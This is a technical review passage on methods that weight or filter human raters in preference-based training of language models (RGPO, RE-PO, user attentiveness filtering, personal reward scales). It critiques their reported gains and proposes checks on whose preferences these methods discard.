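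The weights only moderately reduce the influence of pairs that raters disagree on. In the published formula with its default setting, a unanimous pair has a weight of 0.88. If the raters are equally reliable, a three-to-one vote has a weight of 0.59 and an even split 0.50. A single dissenter among four raters therefore makes the pair count about a third less than a unanimous one, but adds nothing in favor of the answer they preferred. When four raters split evenly over two lists of ways to keep food warm, RGPO still chose one list as the better answer.

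The researchers compared RGPO with an equal-weight vote on MultiPref and HelpSteer2. For HelpSteer2, they included the ratings missing from the public training set. They tested the resulting policies on AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares each policy's answers to 805 prompts with answers from a version of GPT-4. The table gives length-adjusted win rates for the policies trained with DPO.

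| Training data and model | Before training | Equal-weight vote | RGPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, Llama-3-8B | 30.3% | 35.6% | 38.3% |
| MultiPref, Qwen2.5-7B | 49.1% | 50.8% | 52.0% |
| HelpSteer2, Llama-3-8B | 30.3% | 28.8% | 31.8% |
| HelpSteer2, Qwen2.5-7B | 49.1% | 44.3% | 46.4% |

Huang and colleagues also tried SimPO and IPO, two variants of DPO. RGPO raised the length-adjusted win rate in all 12 combinations of dataset, model and training method, by a median of 2.4 points. It lowered the unadjusted win rate in two of the 12. It also lowered the win rate on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, in two.

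The largest gains came with SimPO, including a rise from 28.6% to 40.3% for Llama on HelpSteer2. In that case, SimPO without RGPO had cut the unadjusted win rate from 31.6% before training to 12.3%. RGPO raised it to 25.6%, still below where it started, so much of the improvement was recovery from training that had gone badly.

The method's settings affect the results about as much as the method itself. For Llama trained with DPO on MultiPref, Huang and colleagues tried six values of the setting that controls how sharply the weights vary. The length-adjusted win rate ranged from 36.1% to 39.1% with no clear trend. All six values beat the equal-weight vote on this measure, but three did slightly worse on the unadjusted win rate. They list a single random seed, so some of this variation may be due to chance.

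### Reliability or fewer close calls?

RGPO also changes which pairs the policy learns from. On MultiPref, 12% of pairs were ties under an equal-weight vote, compared with 29% under RGPO. On HelpSteer2, the share rose from 12% to 32%. Since the researchers excluded ties from training, RGPO left 7,424 MultiPref pairs instead of 9,177. The paper presents the shorter training time on MultiPref, about 19% less per epoch, as a gain in efficiency, but the number of pairs also fell by 19%.

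Excluding items could therefore explain some of the improvement. The researchers tested the two parts of RGPO separately on MultiPref with Llama and DPO.

| Version | Win rate | Length-adjusted win rate | Arena-Hard win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight vote | 39.5% | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Weights for pairs only | 39.0% | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| New labels and ties only | 40.1% | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Both | 40.7% | 38.3% | 46.6% |

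Weighting the pairs alone did almost nothing. Most of the gain came from the step that relabels pairs and removes more ties. The researchers also tried removing judgments that raters had marked as guesses or low-confidence. This did less well than RGPO, but it removed only 4% of individual judgments. A closer comparison would drop the same number of contested pairs using plain vote counts, without estimating anyone's reliability.

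On MultiPref, which identifies its 227 raters, most estimated reliabilities fell between 0.5 and 0.8. Huang and colleagues found that scores below 0.4 belonged mainly to raters who had judged very few pairs. Those raters lost influence because the model had little information about them. Shrinkage would have reduced this problem.

HelpSteer2 has no rater IDs, so the researchers treated the first judgment in every list as one person's, the second as another's, and so on for six positions. About 1,000 people worked on the dataset, so each position mixes many people's judgments, and RGPO could not have learned which people were reliable.

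The researchers argue that the positions still carry information because their scores differ systematically. The first three positions had higher and less varied scores, and the fourth and fifth had larger score gaps between the two answers. Nvidia's practice of adding two raters only when the first three disagreed strongly could explain this. If the positions follow the order of collection, the fourth and fifth contain mostly disputed answers, and their "reliability" partly reflects how difficult the items are. So the gains on HelpSteer2 are weak evidence for weighting individual raters.

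### Letting the policy judge the raters

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, use the policy itself to estimate reliability. During DPO training, the policy's current probabilities imply a chance p that the answer a rater chose is really the better one. If the rater's estimated reliability is η, the chance that the recorded choice is correct is

w = p · η / [p · η + (1 − p) · (1 − η)]

The method then trains the policy toward w instead of certainty, and moves its estimate of the rater's reliability toward the average w of their recent choices. This is the Crowd-BT model from the section on reliability, except that the policy replaces the separate set of rewards.

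As in Crowd-BT, very surprising choices have little influence. If a rater with 90% reliability chooses an answer that the policy gives a 10% chance of being better, w is 50%, and RE-PO pushes toward the rater's choice less than half as hard as ordinary DPO would. By Cao and colleagues' formulas, the update pushes toward the other answer only when the rater's reliability is below 50%, because above that level w is always higher than p. They nonetheless describe the update for a probable error as flipping toward the other answer.

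This means the starting model has some influence on which raters the method treats as reliable. With DPO, all implied rewards are zero at the start, so p is 50% for every pair and early training follows the raters. SimPO and another variant, CPO, have no reference model and calculate p from the policy's own probabilities, so raters who agree with the untrained policy can be rated more reliable from the first step. The researchers warn that a badly misaligned starting model could lead RE-PO to assign high confidence to wrong labels.

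On MultiPref, RE-PO raised the length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 36.7% to 41.1% for Llama-3-8B and from 28.8% to 31.8% for Mistral-7B. With DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp as the judge, the gains were 4.1 points for Llama and 2.7 for Mistral, so they don't depend on a single judge model.

RE-PO's gains may not depend on telling raters apart. In their main experiments, Cao and colleagues used datasets without rater IDs and treated all the labels as one rater's. With DPO, RE-PO still raised Mistral's score by 7.0 points and Llama's by 3.3. The benefit could come largely from giving less weight to surprising labels, whoever supplied them. Training on MultiPref with one reliability estimate for all raters would show how much the individual estimates add.

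The 7-point gain also comes from the best settings the researchers tried. Mistral's win rate was 28.5% with ordinary DPO and 35.5% with those settings, but between 30.1% and 33.4% with the others. Label smoothing, which treats every label as slightly uncertain, beat RE-PO on Mistral with CPO.

Most of the 227 MultiPref raters received reliability scores near 100%, and a smaller group scored much lower. Cao and colleagues call the smaller group noisy, but the scores can't distinguish careless raters from consistent dissenters. To check accuracy, they treated GPT-4o's preferences as the truth, added errors to copies of a dataset, and showed that RE-PO's estimates closely followed the true error rates. This check doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because none of the simulated raters had different values.

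### Filtering out inattentive users

ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better. In *Users as Annotators*, Cai and Li (2025) propose a way to find users who click without reading. The system draws the two answers from different models, one stronger than the other. If attentive users prefer the stronger model's answer with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η chooses it with probability

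½ + η · (μ − ½)

When μ is 0.74, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model in about 37 of 50 comparisons, and a user with an attentiveness of 0.2 picks it in about 27. The method uses only these counts, not the prompts or answers, to estimate each user's attentiveness.

Cai and Li simulated 400 users who each made 50 comparisons. Attentive users always chose the answer that an existing reward model scored higher, and inattentive users often chose at random. Cai and Li then trained Qwen2.5-7B with DPO on comparisons from either all the users or the 80% who seemed most attentive. The table gives win rates over the untrained model.

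| Prompts | Simulated users | All users | Most attentive 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Two types, mostly attentive | 63% | 67% |
| UltraFeedback | Attentiveness varies continuously | 58% | 64% |
| HelpSteer3 | Two types, mostly attentive | 67% | 73% |
| HelpSteer3 | Attentiveness varies continuously | 67% | 68% |

Removing too many users made the policy worse because too little data remained. Filtering also works only when the two models being compared really differ. When both answers came from the same model, attentive and inattentive users looked alike, so filtering did not help. Selecting users by their true attentiveness would have raised the win rate from 59% to 67%.

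Part of the benefit may come from training the policy to favor the preferred responses more strongly. With two types of user, about 91% of all labels match the reward model's choice. A perfect filter would raise that to 99%, doubling the log odds from 2.3 to 4.6. For the optimal DPO policy, this is like halving β. Training on all users with a lower β would show how much of the gain requires a filter.

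All attentive users in the simulation also share one reward model, so it can't show whether the filter removes attentive users whose preferences differ from the majority's. Suppose a real user reads every answer carefully but likes short, plain replies, and so prefers the stronger model only 55% of the time. That user would choose it in about 27 or 28 of 50 comparisons, like the inattentive user above, and the filter would probably remove both. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or taking their prompts into account when μ differs between people. But if the groups depend on topics, two people who ask the same questions and want different answers would still share one μ.

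### Training policies with personal scales

PEBS, which estimates a slope and an offset for each rater, keeps each person's rewards in the same order as long as the slope is positive. If each prompt belongs to one person, the offset cancels. Under the penalized objective, the slope then works like a personal β, letting the policy move further from its starting point for people with steeper slopes.

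Raj briefly reports two tests with policies. The first used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train Qwen-2.5-7B on PRISM prompts against an existing reward model. Once the policy's KL divergence from its starting point reached 1.0, the uncorrected reward collapsed, but the PEBS-corrected reward did not. The gap in judged reward was 2.16, and its confidence interval excluded zero.

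This fits the idea that calibration matters when a policy is trained to maximize reward. However, the correction also rescales the rewards, which changes their weight relative to the KL penalty. Training a third policy with one slope and offset for everyone would show whether the effect came from fitting the correction to each person.

In the second test, Raj relabeled the comparisons using the corrected rewards and trained new policies with DPO. Pair accuracy on people whose data the policies had not seen rose by 12.9 points for Mistral-7B, averaged over seven runs, and by 8.8 points for Llama-3-8B in a single run. But correcting for personal scales may not have caused these gains. When one person judged both answers, correcting with a positive slope doesn't change which answer wins. The new labels could still differ from that person's choices because they came from a reward model, and relabeling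 with the uncorrected rewards would have had the same effect. Raj doesn't name the baseline for these gains or report results for that relabeling.

Pair accuracy measures whether training raised the probability of the preferred answer more than that of the rejected one, but not how the policy behaves when it answers freely. Raj cites research on personalized preferences that found rank correlations of only 0.08 to 0.31 between a reward model's pair accuracy and the accuracy of the resulting policy.

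### What a judge's win rate leaves out

A win rate combines all the answers into one average, from one judge's point of view. Suppose 80% of users belong to a majority and 20% to a minority, and we ask them to compare each of two policies with the same reference model.

| | Wins among the majority | Wins among the minority | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Second policy | 70% | 30% | 62% |

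The second policy scores higher overall, although the minority much prefers the first. An AI judge doesn't sample raters from either group. If its preferences match the majority's, removing dissenting raters can raise the win rate by bringing the training data closer to those preferences. Using a second judge, as Cao and colleagues did, helps only if its preferences differ from the first judge's.

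Judges and raters can differ in how they value answer length. Zhang and colleagues found that length was the most common likely cause of disagreement among raters in both MultiPref and HelpSteer2. AlpacaEval 2 discounts wins that come from writing more, which is sensible when comparing models' general ability, but this also sets in advance how much a preference for longer answers should count. Another sign that judges and raters can have different preferences is that Qwen's win rate fell below its starting level after training on HelpSteer2 with all three methods, with or without RGPO. The training may have gone badly, or the policy may have learned preferences that the judge didn't share.

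To find out whose preferences a policy has lost, the developer needs to ask the people whose judgments the method removed or discounted. The comparison could work as follows:

- Train one policy on all the raters and another on the filtered or reweighted data.
- Match the amount of training data and the policies' distance from the starting model, so that neither explains the result.
- Have both the retained and the excluded raters compare the two policies' answers to new prompts, without knowing which is which.
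- Report the results separately for each group of raters.

The excluded raters' choices would also help show whether they click at random or have real preferences. Raters who click at random would favor each policy about half the time. If the excluded raters as a group clearly prefer the policy trained on everyone, the filter removed real preferences. Detecting a preference of 55% against 50% with the usual statistical standards takes about 780 independent comparisons, and more if a few people supply most of them. A third policy, trained after dropping the same number of raters at random, would separate the effect of losing these particular raters from the effect of having fewer raters.

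An easier first check could use MultiPref, which already identifies its raters. Researchers could set aside some of each person's choices before training, then calculate how often the policy's implied rewards match those choices. If RGPO or RE-PO raised agreement for trusted raters and lowered it for discounted ones, researchers would then need to find out whether the discounted raters were careless or wanted something else. Asking those raters to judge some items again would help distinguish the two. Like Raj's second test, this check covers only existing answers, so the developer would still need to show people what the two policies write.
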